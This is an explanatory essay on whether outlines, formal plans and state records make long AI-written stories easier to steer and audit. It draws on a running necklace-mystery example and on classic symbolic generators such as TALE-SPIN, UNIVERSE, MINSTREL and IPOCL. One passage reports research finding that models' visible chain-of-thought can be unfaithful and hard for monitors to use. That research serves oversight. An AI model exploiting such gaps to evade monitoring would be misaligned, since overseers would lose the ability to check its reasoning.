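# Do explicit plans make long AI-generated texts easier to steer and audit?

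## What is an explicit plan, and what should it do for a reader or editor?

In automatic writing, an explicit plan is a readable description of what a text will contain, such as a chapter outline for a novel, that a person or program produces before the text itself. The term also covers a list of the steps that an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to act, for instance by editing files) is about to take. Programs have built stories from various kinds of plans since the 1970s, and many current systems for book-length fiction still produce an outline first. The alternative is end-to-end generation, in which the model goes from the request to the text without having to show any intermediate work.

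People who require a plan usually hope that it will make the text easier to steer and easier to audit, but the same outline might help a great deal with one and hardly at all with the other. Suppose that in a twelve-chapter mystery, a maid notices a thread of blue silk on a window latch in chapter 3, the owner's sister steals a necklace in chapter 4, and the detective exposes the sister in chapter 11. An editor who wants to make the gardener the thief instead needs to steer the text, while one who wants to know whether anyone ever explains the blue thread needs to audit it.

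### Why long texts contradict themselves

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This loop has no step for revising chapter 3 when chapter 11 turns out differently, and it keeps no separate list of plot facts, such as who stole what.

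Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that characters, events and foreshadowing accumulate roughly in proportion to length, but each new passage has to fit all of them. The number of constraints therefore grows faster than the text. If each chapter of the mystery establishes ten facts, chapter 2 has to fit ten earlier facts and chapter 12 has to fit 110, for a total of 660 constraints across the twelve chapters. A book of twenty-four chapters would have 2,760, more than four times as many for twice the length.

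Errors need not multiply at that rate, since models meet most of these obligations. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and ran an automated checker on the results. The number of contradictions rose roughly in line with length. Two Qwen models were also less certain in the faulty passages, where entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) was 12% and 19% higher than in the text as a whole. A natural reading is that the established fact did too little to narrow the choice of next token.

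Since a longer story has more room for error, researchers often report consistency error density, the number of contradictions found per 10,000 words. Density doesn't always rise with length. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models had a lower density in stories four times as long. The total still matters to an editor, who has to fix every contradiction. Density also depends on how many contradictions the checker finds. Li, Guo and colleagues' checker gave GPT-5 a density of about 0.1. Wan and Chen, who counted the same way with a newer model as judge, got more than 5 for a later OpenAI model that wrote each story in a single call. The later model was almost certainly not fifty times worse, so densities are worth comparing only when they come from the same checker.

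### Outlines, formal plans and state records

An outline is an explicit plan in ordinary language, usually a list or tree of events or chapters. For the mystery, it might have twelve entries, including "Chapter 4: the sister takes the necklace during dinner." Anyone can read and edit an outline, but it leaves out details. Wan and Chen object that most systems fix the outline before writing any chapters, so details that emerge during the writing don't constrain what comes later. If the model invented the blue thread while writing a chapter, the outline would not include it.

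A formal plan uses symbols instead of sentences so that a program can check it. The reference entry *Story Generator Algorithms* describes such a plan as having a starting state, a goal, and actions with conditions that must hold before and after them. A causal link records that one event makes true a condition that a later event needs. For example, the sister can open the jewel case in chapter 4 because she copies the key in chapter 2. If an editor deletes the copying, a program can report that the theft is now impossible. A symbolic system builds its stories entirely from hand-written formal rules, goals and facts. A hybrid system combines a language model with a formal planner, a formal plan or rule-like checks.

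A state record is a structured list of what is currently true in the story and what has been set up but not yet resolved, which the system updates during writing. NSTAgent, Wan and Chen's system, keeps one in three parts: a snapshot of each character (location, goals, knowledge, possessions and so on), past events that may matter later, and open promises such as a planted clue. The model submits one update after each chapter. After chapter 3, the blue thread would go onto the list of promises and stay there until the model marked it as resolved. A state record is only partly a plan, because most of it describes the story so far. NSTAgent uses it alongside an outline, which stays fixed during writing. The record stays fairly compact. At 100,000 words, it held about a dozen characters, fewer than ten open promises, and a list of past events much shorter than the story.

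With end-to-end generation, the editor has only the request and the finished text. If she wants the gardener to be the thief, she can change the request and get a whole new book, or ask for a revision and reread everything. To check the blue thread, she has to read all twelve chapters or ask another model to. The model may still have had a plan, because planning can happen in its internal activations without being written down. This is called latent planning, and it is the subject of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

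### Steerability and auditability

Steerability is how reliably a person can get an intended change in the text, and with how much effort. *Automatic Story Generation*, a survey by Alabdulkarim, Li and Peng (2021), defines the related idea of controllability as the power of a user's input to influence the result. But an editor can influence a text a great deal without getting the change she intended.

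Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, build the user's goal into the definition. They split the distance between what a user wants and what she gets into two gaps:

total shortfall = (best possible output − best output the model can produce) + (best output the model can produce − output the user gets)

Only the second bracket measures steerability. To isolate it, they took an output from a model, showed it to people and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it, so that the target was certainly within the model's reach. With image generators, judges rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. After five tries the last image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. A smaller study of language models went much the same way. So a model may be perfectly able to write a superb gardener version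 and the editor may still fail to get it out. (The measure has an odd limit: a model that can only ever write one book is perfectly steerable. It needs a measure of quality beside it.)

When a model rewrites a text, it can make the requested change too strongly or too weakly, and it can also cause side effects, which are changes nobody asked for. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) represents the requested and actual changes as arrows in a space whose dimensions are measurable attributes, such as length, formality and reading difficulty. Error along the requested direction means too much or too little change, and error at right angles to it means side effects. On a scale where 0 means that all the movement went in the requested direction and 1 means that none did, the median for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.72. That model is old by now, but the distinction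 still applies. Suppose an editor asks for the gardener to steal the necklace instead of the sister. If the gardener steals it in chapter 4 but the sister still confesses in chapter 11, the change was too small. If the detective also acquires a new name, that is a side effect.

Changing a plot, unlike changing length or formality, can require other changes that nobody asked for. A gardener is unlikely to leave blue silk on a window latch, so chapter 3 probably has to change too. The editor must distinguish these necessary changes from damage, and a plan with a good account of what depends on what could help her.

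Auditability is how reliably a person or program can find faults in the text and trace where they came from. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which is about software agents rather than novels, separates auditability, a property of the system, from auditing, the activity, because even the most diligent auditor can't complete a check if the record lacks the information it requires. A log might show that an agent queried a database but omit the query. The paper proves a simple general version of this point. If a rule depends on a field missing from the record, compliance is undecidable from that record, however many events the log contains. Similarly, if an outline has no entry for clues, the auditor of the blue thread has to check the text itself.

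Reading the text unaided is a weak fallback. Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions. Two professional web novelists found 17.1% of them, while the automated checker found 55%. The novelists earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so the 17.1% reflects hurried reading, though much real checking is also hurried.

### Four tests of a plan

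If a plan is to be of use to a reader or editor, it should pass four tests:

1. People can read it.
2. The text follows it.
3. Changing it changes the text as intended.
4. Checking it reveals faults that matter in the text.

Steering depends most directly on the test of changing the plan, and auditing on the test of checking it. A plan can pass any one of the four tests and fail another.

Readers need to be able to understand a plan as well as see it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in its companion report on agents, distinguishes whether people can reconstruct what an agent did from whether they can understand it. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) similarly complain that tools that display an agent's every step still leave the reviewer to work out which steps matter for a given conclusion. Most editors could not use a formal plan of the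 mystery that ran to four hundred pages of symbols, even though it would be complete.

A readable plan may have little to do with the finished text. Plan adherence is the degree to which the finished text or actions carry out the plan. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books to write a layered plan and then the book, but they left improving plan adherence to future work. If the mystery drifted from its outline halfway through, the outline would be a poor guide to chapter 11, where the detective is supposed to expose the thief.

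A text that follows its plan closely also inherits the plan's mistakes. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) notes that logical errors in the early steps of an outline often spread to later parts, and that a rigid outline makes complex revisions hard without extensive rewriting. Suppose the editor replaces "sister" with "gardener" in the entry for chapter 4 but forgets the entry for chapter 11. A model that follows every entry will then have the detective expose the sister, who is now innocent.

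Checking the plan can also miss problems in the text. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) ranked seven writing systems by their outlines and again by their finished texts, and the two rankings correlated only moderately. This is weak evidence, because the study is small and the same model did the writing and the judging, but the result is unsurprising. An outline with no errors can still lead to a book in which the sister's eyes are green in chapter 2 and brown in chapter 9, and checking the outline won't catch this if it never mentioned her eyes.

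A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, is a harder case. It may well contain a plan, such as a note that the sister should do it in chapter 4. But nobody has offered it as a plan, and the text need not follow it. Researchers therefore ask about its faithfulness, which is how far a stated plan or line of reasoning reflects what produced the output. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often come with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems, even when nothing pushes the model to hide anything. A good result is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning before it is sound.

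Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that even if a model's reasoning is faithful, a checker may not be able to use it. They gave a jury of language models some computer code, another model's reasoning about its security flaws, that model's answer and the reference answer. The jury graded the analyses correctly 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. Yet there was borderline evidence that the reasoning was connected to the model's internal computation. In a separate experiment, a monitor could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the visible reasoning may have contributed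 nothing.

A book can also match its outline, which is called plan adherence, without the outline having caused the text, which is what faithfulness requires. This happens when the model would have written the same story anyway. An editor would discover it if she changed the thief in the outline from the sister to another character and the model still had the sister steal the necklace.

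## What could authors change and inspect in symbolic story generators?

Symbolic story generators built a structure of events from hand-written rules, then printed the events as an outline or turned them into simple sentences. If an editor changed the necklace thief in that structure from the sister to the gardener, the text would change to match, because the program had no other source for the event. Plan adherence was therefore close to automatic. The systems differed in which parts of a story a person could set beforehand and in how much they recorded about their choices.

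### TALE-SPIN and its characters' goals

TALE-SPIN, the subject of Meehan's dissertation *The Metanovel* (1976), generated stories about animals with simple needs. The user specified the characters, their personalities and their relationships, and the program determined what they would do.

*EP 5.2* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008), part of a book draft, follows one of the dissertation's stories. The user asked for a bear and a bird, added a worm that the bear knew about, and made the bear, Arthur, hungry. Arthur's first goal was to stop being hungry, which led to the goal of having honey and then to the goal of finding out where some was. For each goal the program had a list of methods, each with preconditions. To get information out of the bird, Arthur could ask, bargain or threaten, but a character doesn't threaten someone he likes a lot. When the program lacked a fact it needed, such as how much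 Arthur thought the bird liked him, it asked the user. The answers could affect what characters did. In an example from *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (Dehn, 1981), a bear who believes a bird is his friend can ask for a favour outright, but if he thinks the relationship is cooler he has to offer something in return, such as a worm.

The user could change the course of a story in this way without being able to change its end. Arthur never had a chance of a meal. Neither animal knew of any food for bears, and the program had no rule for going out to look for some, so his plans would have failed whatever the user answered. (Meehan also built a mode that fixed the world in advance to produce particular stories, including versions of Aesop's fables.)

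TALE-SPIN kept an unusually clear record of who believed what. It stored each fact under whoever believed it, and true facts under the system itself. When the bird lied to Arthur about a bee with a hive full of honey, the program stored the bee, the hive and the honey in the bird's memory as things he did not believe. It then added them to Arthur's beliefs, but never stored them as true, so anyone checking the record could tell a lie from a contradiction. The program also recorded failed goals and why they failed. Before Meehan added this, one bear offered a bird a worm for telling him where to find honey, asked the same bird where to find a worm, offered a worm for that information, and kept repeating this endlessly.

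A change to one rule could alter any story in which the rule applied. In an early version of Meehan's program, characters knew that someone was nearby only if he spoke. Henry Ant slipped into a river beside his friend Bill Bird and drowned because he couldn't call for help. Meehan then made characters notice one another's movements, and Bill saved Henry. In another version, the program treated gravity as a character that took hold of Henry and moved them both into the river. Gravity drowned because it had no friend to pull it out. Meehan fixed this by having gravity push Henry instead.

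### UNIVERSE and its author's goals

*Minstrel, Universe, and the Author* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2006) reports that critics of TALE-SPIN objected that it planned for its characters' goals and never for the author's. UNIVERSE put the author's goals first. *Story Telling as Planning and Learning* (Lebowitz, 1985) describes it as a program for outlining soap operas, which can continue indefinitely. One of its goals was to "churn" two lovers, or keep them apart with new obstacles. Soap operas depend on this goal, though the lovers themselves would never choose it.

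The program met such goals with plot fragments, which are hand-written recipes for a stretch of plot. The forced-marriage fragment had roles for two lovers, the woman's husband and the husband's parent. The program could use it only if the parent scored below −5 for niceness. The fragment then set seven subgoals: the parent threatens the woman, she leaves her lover, someone worries about him, he takes up with someone else, the parent is removed from the story, the woman divorces, and the program either reunites the lovers or churns them again.

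UNIVERSE repeatedly picked an author goal whose prerequisites were in place, picked a fragment that would achieve it, preferably along with other pending goals, and added the fragment's subgoals to its list of goals. When it reached an actual event, it printed the event. It also printed the goal it was working on, the fragments it had considered and the characters who could have filled a role, so an author could see the alternatives as well as the choice. To get the jilted lover, Neil, involved with someone, it listed four possible fragments and chose a seduction, then listed Daphne and Renee as candidates and chose Daphne. The run ended with the goal of reuniting the lovers and a note that there were no acceptable plans, which showed the author where the program had got stuck.

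Lebowitz ran the program again with one more goal, to get Neil and Renee together. This time Renee seduced Neil. In the first run she had tried to kill the threatening father-in-law, but the program would not use her in both roles, so Alex made the attempt instead. Every other event stayed the same. This is close to what an editor wants when changing the thief in a story, with only the requested change and the one further change it requires. But it is a single demonstration on a very short outline, and Renee might have been chosen without the new goal, since the program had picked Daphne as the seducer at random in the first run. The printed record doesn't show whether the goal made the difference, because it lists the new seducer and the new killer without giving a reason for either. The reasons come from Lebowitz's commentary.

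Changing a rule was riskier. Lebowitz loosened the forced-marriage fragment so that either lover could be the married one and the parent could be less nasty. The program could then use the fragment to churn a couple it had not fit before, with the man's father-in-law making the threat. He admitted that the plausible result was partly luck, because the program did not check whether the looser fragment still made sense. He worked out by hand how far he could safely loosen it. For example, he could replace the marriage with any lasting relationship, but not with two people merely being roommates.

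His analysis also found that one subgoal, in which someone worries about the jilted man, had no causal role. He kept it in case it served a purpose he hadn't identified. A reader could therefore use the record to find which subgoal had made a character called Marlena worry about Neil, but even the program's author couldn't explain what purpose her worry served.

The best-known story attributed to UNIVERSE is a summary of the television serial *Days of Our Lives*. Lebowitz gave it as an example of what he hoped to generate, but several prominent writers have presented it as the program's output (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008, *EP 7.2*), so it doesn't show what UNIVERSE could do. The program had only 65 plot fragments by 1987.

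### MINSTREL and its stored scenes

MINSTREL, which wrote stories about King Arthur's knights, also had goals for the author, such as choosing a theme, adding foreshadowing and checking that characters had motives. Tearse, Mawhorter and colleagues rebuilt the program from its designer's dissertation. Their paper, *Lessons Learned From a Rational Reconstruction of Minstrel* (2012), explains that MINSTREL started from a story template and worked through a queue of goals in order of priority. If it couldn't achieve a goal, it halved the goal's priority and put it back in the queue, since work on other goals might change the story enough to make it achievable. It eventually dropped goals that kept failing.

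To fill in a scene, MINSTREL searched a library of stored scenes. If nothing matched, it altered the request, searched again, and reversed the alteration in whatever it found. *A Case-Based Model of Creativity* (Turner, 1991) shows this with a library of two scenes. In the first, a knight kills a troll with his sword and accidentally injures himself, and in the second, a lady drinks a potion to make herself ill. Asked for a scene in which a knight kills himself, the program broadened the request to a knight who kills something, found the troll fight, and put the knight in the troll's place, so that he died by his own sword. It also changed death to injury and the knight to anyone, found the lady with the potion, and reversed both changes to get a knight who poisons himself. In a third version, the knight fought a dragon in order to die.

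The program printed each alteration and the stored scene it led to, so an author could trace a strange scene back to its source. But the published trace seems to swap two sources. It lists the potion scene just before the dragon story and the troll fight just before the poisoning, which contradicts Turner's explanation of the poisoning. An author using the trace to fix the poisoning would have edited the wrong scene.

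An author could change the request, the methods of alteration or the library. The library probably mattered most, because Tearse and colleagues report from the dissertation that 88% of searches in the original system matched a stored scene without alteration. The effect of a change was hard to test because the original program chose at random which part of a request to alter and did not reuse a solution it had already used twice for the same request. An author who edited a goal and ran the program again could not easily tell whether a new scene came from her edit or from how the program avoided repetition.

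### A causal plan for the necklace theft

Partial-order causal-link planning records the dependencies between events in the plan. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014; first appeared in 2010) describes the standard method before extending it. A plan has four parts: a set of steps, a record of which characters and objects fill the roles in them, constraints on the order of the steps, and causal links. The order is partial because the planner orders two steps only when there is a reason to.

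An author supplies the opening facts, the outcome and a library of possible actions. For the theft, suppose that at the start the owner has the key to the jewel case, the necklace is in the case, and the sister is downstairs. At the end the sister must have the necklace and the owner must have the key, so that nobody suspects anything yet. The library contains these actions:

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
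|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow the key | Owner has the key | Sister has the key | Owner has the key |
| Copy the key | Sister has the key | Sister has a copy | (nothing) |
| Return the key | Sister has the key | Owner has the key | Sister has the key |
| Go upstairs | Sister is downstairs | Sister is upstairs | Sister is downstairs |
| Take the necklace | Sister is upstairs, sister has a copy, necklace is in the case | Sister has the necklace | Necklace is in the case |

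The planner works backwards from the outcome:

1. It creates a dummy first step that produces the opening facts and a dummy last step that needs the outcome. Each part of the outcome is now an open condition, which is something that a step needs and that the plan does not yet supply.
2. It picks the open condition "sister has the necklace" and looks for an action that makes it true. It adds the taking of the necklace, orders it before the last step, and records a causal link between the two. The three things that this action needs become open conditions. The opening facts supply one of them, since the necklace is already in the case.
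3. To supply the copy, it adds copying the key. Copying needs the key, so it adds borrowing, which the opening facts allow. To get the sister upstairs, it adds going upstairs, which they also allow.
4. One open condition remains: the owner must have the key at the end. The opening facts seem to supply this too, so the planner tries a link from the first step to the last. But borrowing the key makes the condition false in between. A step that could undo a link's condition in this way is called a threat. The planner can usually move the threatening step after the link or before it, but nothing can come after the last step or before the first. It therefore abandons this link and adds returning the key.
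5. Returning the key causes another threat, because copying needs the sister to have it. The return can't come before the borrowing, so the planner orders it after the copying.

If an action's roles are still unfilled, the planner can remove a threat in a third way, by filling them with different characters or objects so that the two steps no longer clash. Once no open conditions or threats are left, the plan is complete. The sister must borrow the key before copying it, and must have both copied it and gone upstairs before she takes the necklace. She can return the key at any time after copying it, so an editor can safely put the return in chapter 3, before the theft, or in chapter 5, after it.

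A program can also follow the causal links to answer questions about why or how something happened, without interpreting any prose. If someone asks why the sister borrowed the key, the program follows the link from borrowing to copying and the next one to the theft, and answers that she wanted to make a copy that would open the case. If someone asks how she could open the case, it follows the same links backwards.

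The planner adds an action only to supply something that a later step or the outcome needs, so the maid would never find the blue thread for no reason, as she could in an outline. An author who wanted the clue would have to ask for something that depended on it, such as the detective knowing who had been at the window.

To make the gardener the thief, the author would change the outcome to "gardener has the necklace" and run the planner again. If he starts in the garden, the planner has to find a way to get him upstairs. If the library has no suitable action, the search fails and she learns that the change is impossible under the current rules. Otherwise, she gets a valid theft, but perhaps a very different one. The planner doesn't try to preserve the old plan, so it may make changes she didn't ask for as well as those the new thief requires.

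### Giving characters a reason to act

The links are less useful for explaining why the sister returned the key. That action is linked directly to the last step, so the explanation is that she returned the key because the author wanted the owner to have it. No link explains why the sister wanted the necklace.

Riedl and Young illustrate the problem with a king, a knight and a princess. The author wants a story in which the princess ends up locked in a tower and the king ends up dead. An ordinary planner can have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower. This plan is valid but makes a baffling story. A scoring rule that favours believable plans might not prevent this, because the planner could still find a short, baffling plan first and stop. Riedl and Young therefore changed the definition of a complete plan.

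The IPOCL planner groups actions into "frames of commitment". Each frame consists of a character, a goal, and the actions the character takes to reach it, the last of which achieves the goal. Something must give the character a reason to adopt the goal before any of those actions begin. Every action must belong to at least one frame, except accidents and other events that nobody needs to intend. If an action that needs a frame still lacks one when the rest of the plan is finished, the planner goes back and tries something else.

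In the theft, the sister's goal would be to have the necklace. Borrowing the key, copying it and going upstairs can all join that frame because they make the theft possible. The planner would still have to give her a motive. The owner might announce that the necklace is for sale after promising it to her, if the author had written a suitable action. Returning the key doesn't help the theft, so it needs a separate reason, perhaps that the owner asks for it back.

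A character's goal can differ from the author's. In one of Riedl and Young's examples, the author wants the President to become corrupt. The planner has a villain bribe him, and gives the villain the goal of controlling the President. To explain where the money came from, it has the villain coerce a hero into handing it over. The reason for the villain's ambition is one of the opening facts, which Riedl and Young accept as valid, though perhaps not very satisfying. An auditor looking for a motive in such a plan may therefore find an event in the story, or only a fact the author declared.

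Riedl and Young tested whether readers would understand the characters better. They gave an ordinary planner and IPOCL the same story world, loosely based on *Aladdin*, and the same outcome, in which King Jafar marries Jasmine and the genie dies. A simple program turned the first plan from each into English. In the ordinary planner's story, Aladdin sets off, kills a dragon, takes a magic lamp from its body and hands it to Jafar, all without explanation. In IPOCL's story, Jafar first falls in love with Jasmine and orders Aladdin, who is loyal to him, to fetch the lamp.

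Thirty-two computer science students each read one of the stories, assigned at random. They then rated possible answers to questions about why characters acted as they did, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). The ordinary story had 52 question-and-answer pairs, and the longer IPOCL story had 82. QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions about stories, used each plan to predict which answers readers would find good and which poor. If a story conveyed its characters' reasons well, readers' ratings should match those predictions.

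| Average rating | Ordinary planner | IPOCL | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted to be good | 2.99 | 3.20 | < 0.0585 |
| Answers predicted to be poor | 1.30 | 1.19 | < 0.05 |

Both differences were in the expected direction, but they were small. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they could detect a difference only in that direction, and neither result would have reached the usual 5% threshold in a two-tailed test. Each planner produced only one story, and the two groups answered different questions. IPOCL's story was longer and explicitly stated several motives, such as Jafar's wish to marry Jasmine. Riedl and Young doubted that the length or the explicit statements explained the results, but they had not controlled for either. The experiment is modest evidence that the extra structure helps readers, but it can't separate the effect of planning the motives from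 the effect of stating them.

Readers of the ordinary story still gave the supposedly good answers an average of almost 3 out of 4. Riedl and Young found that people tended to accept an explanation if nothing in the story ruled it out. This matters for auditing because a reader who fills in a missing motive may never notice that it is missing, whereas a program that checks for actions outside every frame will always detect the gap.

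### What exactly does the planner guarantee?

An ordinary causal-link planner guarantees that its plan will achieve the outcome if the opening facts hold and every action has exactly the effects in its definition. The steps can then happen in any order the constraints allow, and each will be possible when its turn comes. IPOCL also guarantees that every non-exempt action serves a goal of the character who performs it, and that the character had a recorded reason to adopt that goal beforehand.

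The guarantee depends on how complete the rules are. The theft plan allows the sister to go upstairs first and then borrow and copy the key in the bedroom, though few bedrooms have key-cutting equipment. This is possible because none of the actions in the table specifies where it has to take place. An author who notices the problem can fix it by adding a precondition. Someone has to write all these rules by hand, which takes a lot of work.

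A guarantee about finished plans doesn't ensure that the planner will finish one. IPOCL took about 12.3 hours to produce the *Aladdin* story, 11.6 of them spent managing computer memory, and generated more than 1.8 million partial plans. To do even this, it needed a hand-written list of goals that Riedl and Young considered reasonable for each character, with a heavy penalty for any other goal. With only general-purpose guidance, it ran out of memory before finding a story. Authors could also change this list, which was a powerful control because it determined which motives the planner would favour.

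IPOCL can't generate some stories at all, because every goal that a character acts on has to succeed. The planner can let a villain achieve his goal and a hero achieve an opposing one later, but it can't show the villain trying and failing. It could therefore produce a story in which the sister hides her guilt successfully and is exposed afterwards, but not one in which her plan to hide it goes wrong, as such plans usually do in mysteries.

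## Why were symbolic story generators still hard to steer?

To make the necklace mystery sadder with a causal-link planner, the editor first has to decide what would make it sad, perhaps that the sister steals the necklace to pay for her son's operation and he dies anyway. Then she has to add the son's death to the required outcome, write actions that could lead to it, and make sure the new actions don't give the planner a silly shortcut somewhere else. The programmer can easily inspect the system because he can read and change every rule, but someone must turn the editor's wish into goals and rules before the program can use it.

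MINSTREL came closer to accepting such a request, because it built its stories around themes. The narratologist Marie-Laure Ryan, in *Story generation then and now*, retells its story for the theme "Hasty Impulse Regretted". Lancelot loves Andrea, sees her kissing another knight and kills him, then learns that the knight was her brother. Lancelot becomes a hermit and Andrea a nun. The story is sad, but Turner had hand-coded its sequence of a decision based on a false belief, a discovery, and regret that comes too late. Becoming a hermit or a nun was the program's standard ending for every unhappy situation that nobody could undo. An author who wanted another kind of sadness had to write another template.

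### The cost of a story world

Symbolic programs had no general knowledge, so someone had to write down even the most obvious facts. In Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow, the fox flatters the crow into singing, and the crow drops its cheese. Ryan explains that TALE-SPIN needed rules stating that singing requires an open mouth, that an open mouth doesn't support an object inside it, and that unsupported objects fall.

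All this work yielded few stories. Wardrip-Fruin (2006), in *Turner's Minstrel, part 2*, reports that MINSTREL took about 17,000 lines of code, plus 10,000 for the tools underneath, and produced roughly ten stories of half a page to a page each, or about 2,700 lines of code per story. The ratio is a little unfair to Turner, who was trying to model creativity and gave the program the equivalent of only one or two stories to work from. Still, Tearse and colleagues note that when Turner had MINSTREL write six stories in a row, it had used up its library by the sixth.

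Other programs were just as specialised. *Off the Beaten Plot*, a survey of story generators by Montfort and Kusnick, describes GESTER (1989), which imitated Old French epics and could start from only two situations, in which a man either lacked a wife or wanted to conquer a city. BRUTUS (1999) specialised in betrayal. In a comment on a post by Wardrip-Fruin, Malcolm Ryan complained that theses on story generation tended to show one impressive story and rarely the input behind it. He feared that programmers were hiding the story in the input for the program to find. If so, they controlled the story mainly by writing it themselves beforehand.

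Changing the rules could also have unwanted effects. In Wardrip-Fruin's *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (2006), Meehan recalls that he couldn't predict how a new rule would interact with the others, and that he enjoyed both the good and the bad surprises. Such surprises would be less welcome to an editor who wants a new thief and no other changes.

### TALE-SPIN's failed stories

In one failed story from Meehan's program, gravity drowned. In another, a bear kept offering worms he didn't have. In a third, a crow had a piece of cheese, and because a rule made characters eat any food they had, the crow ate it and left the fox with nothing to do. Meehan fixed this by making the crow not hungry.

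Critics can fairly cite these stories as evidence that the rules were brittle. Hardly any author would think to write down the missing rules, and there is no obvious end to them. Michael Mateas, commenting on Wardrip-Fruin's post, gives an example from a rebuilt version of TALE-SPIN in which police entered a family's home to find out where some drugs were hidden. The rule let the police beat people up for information without requiring them to believe that those people had any. Nobody in the family knew where the drugs were, so the police beat up everyone.

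The same story also supports the defence. A reader can find the rule for coercion and add the missing precondition, and the police will not make that mistake in any later story. Turner made a similar repair when he added a theme about pride to the finished MINSTREL. In the resulting story, a knight called Grunfeld fights a dragon but is wounded "because he fought a knight". Turner traced the error to one method of altering stored scenes, which had left a piece of an old scene in the new one, and corrected it.

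Both sides have a point, because auditing involves finding faults as well as tracing them. The rules made faults easy to trace for the people who had written the rules, but a person still had to find each fault by reading the story. The program's records didn't mark the beatings as a mistake, because no rule forbade them.

It is harder to say whether a larger system would have had more faults. Wardrip-Fruin suspects that more scenes would have led MINSTREL to produce more nonsense. He quotes two other researchers' worry that if its library included a knight who pricked himself while sewing, the program would treat sewing as a way to kill someone. Andrew Stern replies in the comments that people who understood the program could probably keep the work manageable. Tearse and colleagues' rebuilt version partly supports him. It favours small changes to a request and makes used scenes available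 again after a while, so it can keep producing varied stories from a sparser library. However, they measured how well its searches succeeded, not whether readers would find the stories sensible.

### Reasoning that readers never see

TALE-SPIN's characters could speculate elaborately before answering a question. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.4*, shows that little of this reached the reader. In one story, Tom asks Wilma Bird whether she would tell him where to find some berries if he gave her a worm. The next sentence is "Wilma was inclined to lie to Tom." The program printed none of her deliberation between these two sentences, although it printed Tom's entire walk from his chair to her tree, including the stairs and three halls.

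Wardrip-Fruin calls this the Tale-Spin effect, in which a complex process looks simple from the outside. He contrasts it with the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose simple tricks gave an illusion of understanding. People who kept talking to Eliza could see through the illusion. TALE-SPIN's users could only choose from menus, so playing longer would not have revealed the program's complexity. *Three Play Effects* adds that even careful literary critics, including Janet Murray and Espen Aarseth, judged the program by its printed stories and overlooked its more interesting workings.

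A programmer may therefore be able to audit a system that its readers can't. If Wilma's lie seems out of character, the programmer can look up what she believed about Tom. A reader can't even tell whether the lie was generated for a reason or at random.

Showing readers everything would not help much either. Ryan describes a verbose mode that printed TALE-SPIN's inferences, such as that a bee in his beehive knew he was in his beehive. Wardrip-Fruin suggests that the program could have stored its inferences and printed an interesting summary, though he admits this would be tricky. The programmer's advantage can also disappear if the code is lost. Meehan doesn't believe that either university where he worked on the program has kept the original code, and he found no copy among his own papers.

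### When a player can break the plan

Steering is hardest in interactive drama, because the player can change the story at any moment without knowing what the author has planned. Suppose the player is a guest in the house and throws the key to the jewel case into a lake before the sister can copy it. The causal links show immediately that this threatens the theft. The drama manager, the part of the program that keeps the story on course, then has two main options.

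A story manager can block a player's action that threatens the author's plan, for example by having a servant interrupt a guest on the way to the lake. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (2026) tests a manager that predicts the state a player's action would lead to. If that state is problematic, the manager blocks the action and chooses another step, such as an event that moves the story forward. This protects the plan by taking control away from the player, who may notice if it happens often.

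The alternative is to let the key sink and replan around its loss, which researchers call accommodation. The sister might pick the lock instead, if someone has written an action for picking locks. *Modelling Character Knowledge in Plan-Based Interactive Narrative to Extend Accomodative Mediation* (Robertson and Young, 2021) also lets the planner change past events that the player doesn't know about. The planner could add an event in which the sister copied the key the day before, while the guest was out. The player would see no contradiction, but an auditor would have to know that the story's past had changed during play.

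### Façade

The interactive drama *Façade*, which Mateas and Stern released in 2005, shows how much writing this kind of freedom can require. The player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is falling apart, and can type anything to them. *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* (Mateas and Stern, 2005) describes the story as 27 "beats", such as an argument about redecorating, each with preconditions and an effect on the level of tension. When a beat ends, the drama manager looks for an unused one whose preconditions hold and whose effect best fits the author's curve of rising and falling tension.

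The program can follow the curve only by choosing from what someone has already written, which limits how far an editor could use the curve to change a story's mood. In *Writing Façade*, Mateas and Stern (2008) give the full dialogue for a scene in which Trip offers the player a drink. They wrote separate versions for low and medium tension, and for whether the player seems to be on Grace's side. In the calmest version, Trip suggests a martini or a bottle of wine he has been saving. When the tension is higher and the player favours Grace, he offers a drink of his own invention called Grace's Inner Soul, a mixture of "chardonnay, bitters, and lots of ice". An author who wanted a sad version of the scene would have to write that too.

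The whole drama has about 2,500 such pieces of performance, each with one to five lines of dialogue and 40 to 200 lines of code. Writing them took about three person-years, on top of building the software. A performance lasts about 20 minutes and uses at most a quarter of the material.

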